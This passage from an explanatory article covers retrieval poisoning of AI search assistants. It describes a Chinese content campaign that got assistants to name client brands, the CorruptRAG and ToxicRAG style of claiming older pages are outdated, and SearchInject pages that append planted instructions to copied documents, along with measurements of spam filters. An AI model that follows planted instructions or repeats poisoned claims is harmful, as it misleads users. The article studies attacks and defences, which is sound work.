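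Across a larger set of questions, the assistants named the network's clients in 52% of answers and the leading brand in each category in 68%. The clients are real companies, and the assistants would have named some of them anyway. Tang and colleagues could not observe what the assistants would have said without the campaign. They found no link between the number of articles about a client and how often the assistants named it, but they compared only 14 clients and could easily have missed one.

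The campaign does show that an author doesn't need an audience to be cited. The median account on Bilibili, one of the three platforms, had nine followers. Platform mattered more than audience size. In one part of the study, assistants cited 13 of the 62 accounts that had written for the clients on Baidu's own platform and four of the 391 on Bilibili.

### What live ranking adds

A search engine can use reputation to protect itself from unknown websites, but reputation mostly attaches to the site, not to the person writing on it. The Cornell attack and the Chinese campaign both exploit this. To tell a planted comment from an honest one on the same site, a search engine would need information about the account, such as its history or which other accounts publish the same claim at the same time. This information is more useful against a campaign than against a single comment.

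Freshness can help an attacker. In Guerra and colleagues' test, pages tied to a recent event had 3.6 times the average odds of appearing, while pages that confirmed a conspiracy theory had 0.3 times. The researchers suggest that recency may explain the first result and safeguards the second, but their test can't confirm either explanation. A preference for new pages would especially help passages in the style of CorruptRAG or ToxicRAG, since these include the claim that the older pages are out of date.

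Search engines also filter spam, which the benchmark systems do not. In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, tested a filter that combines a page's relevance with signs of spam and planted instructions. The attack pages used old search-spam methods, such as stuffing titles with keywords or copying relevant documents and adding an instruction at the end. With BM25, the filter cut the share of these pages that reached the top ten from 94% to 16%. It wrongly withheld about 0.6% of clean results.

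That filter would probably do less against a false statement in plain prose, which contains no instruction to detect. When the researchers used the spam signals alone, 14% of the planted pages still reached the top ten, and ranking quality on ordinary searches fell by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The combined filter barely lowered ranking quality. Keeping a page out of the results may also prevent less harm than it seems to. In a follow-up with two small language models, Zhou and colleagues confirmed no case in which a model carried out the planted instruction, even without the filter.

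The study used 5,183 scientific abstracts with no links, dates or publisher reputations, so it can't show how much these signals protect a live search product. Most of the researchers work at Google, but they did not test Google Search.

The Natural Questions experiments still lack a live equivalent, which would test one crafted page against the established pages on a question that many people have answered. Without that test, a benchmark's adoption rate can't be used to estimate the success rate on the web. Suppose a model adopted a crafted answer 90% of the time when it retrieved the page, but live search returned the page for only 2% of target questions. Overall success would be under 2%. The 2% is a made-up figure, and people outside the search companies can't easily measure the real one because most products don't show everything they retrieve. The companies could measure it without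 misleading anyone by adding test pages to a private copy of their own index.
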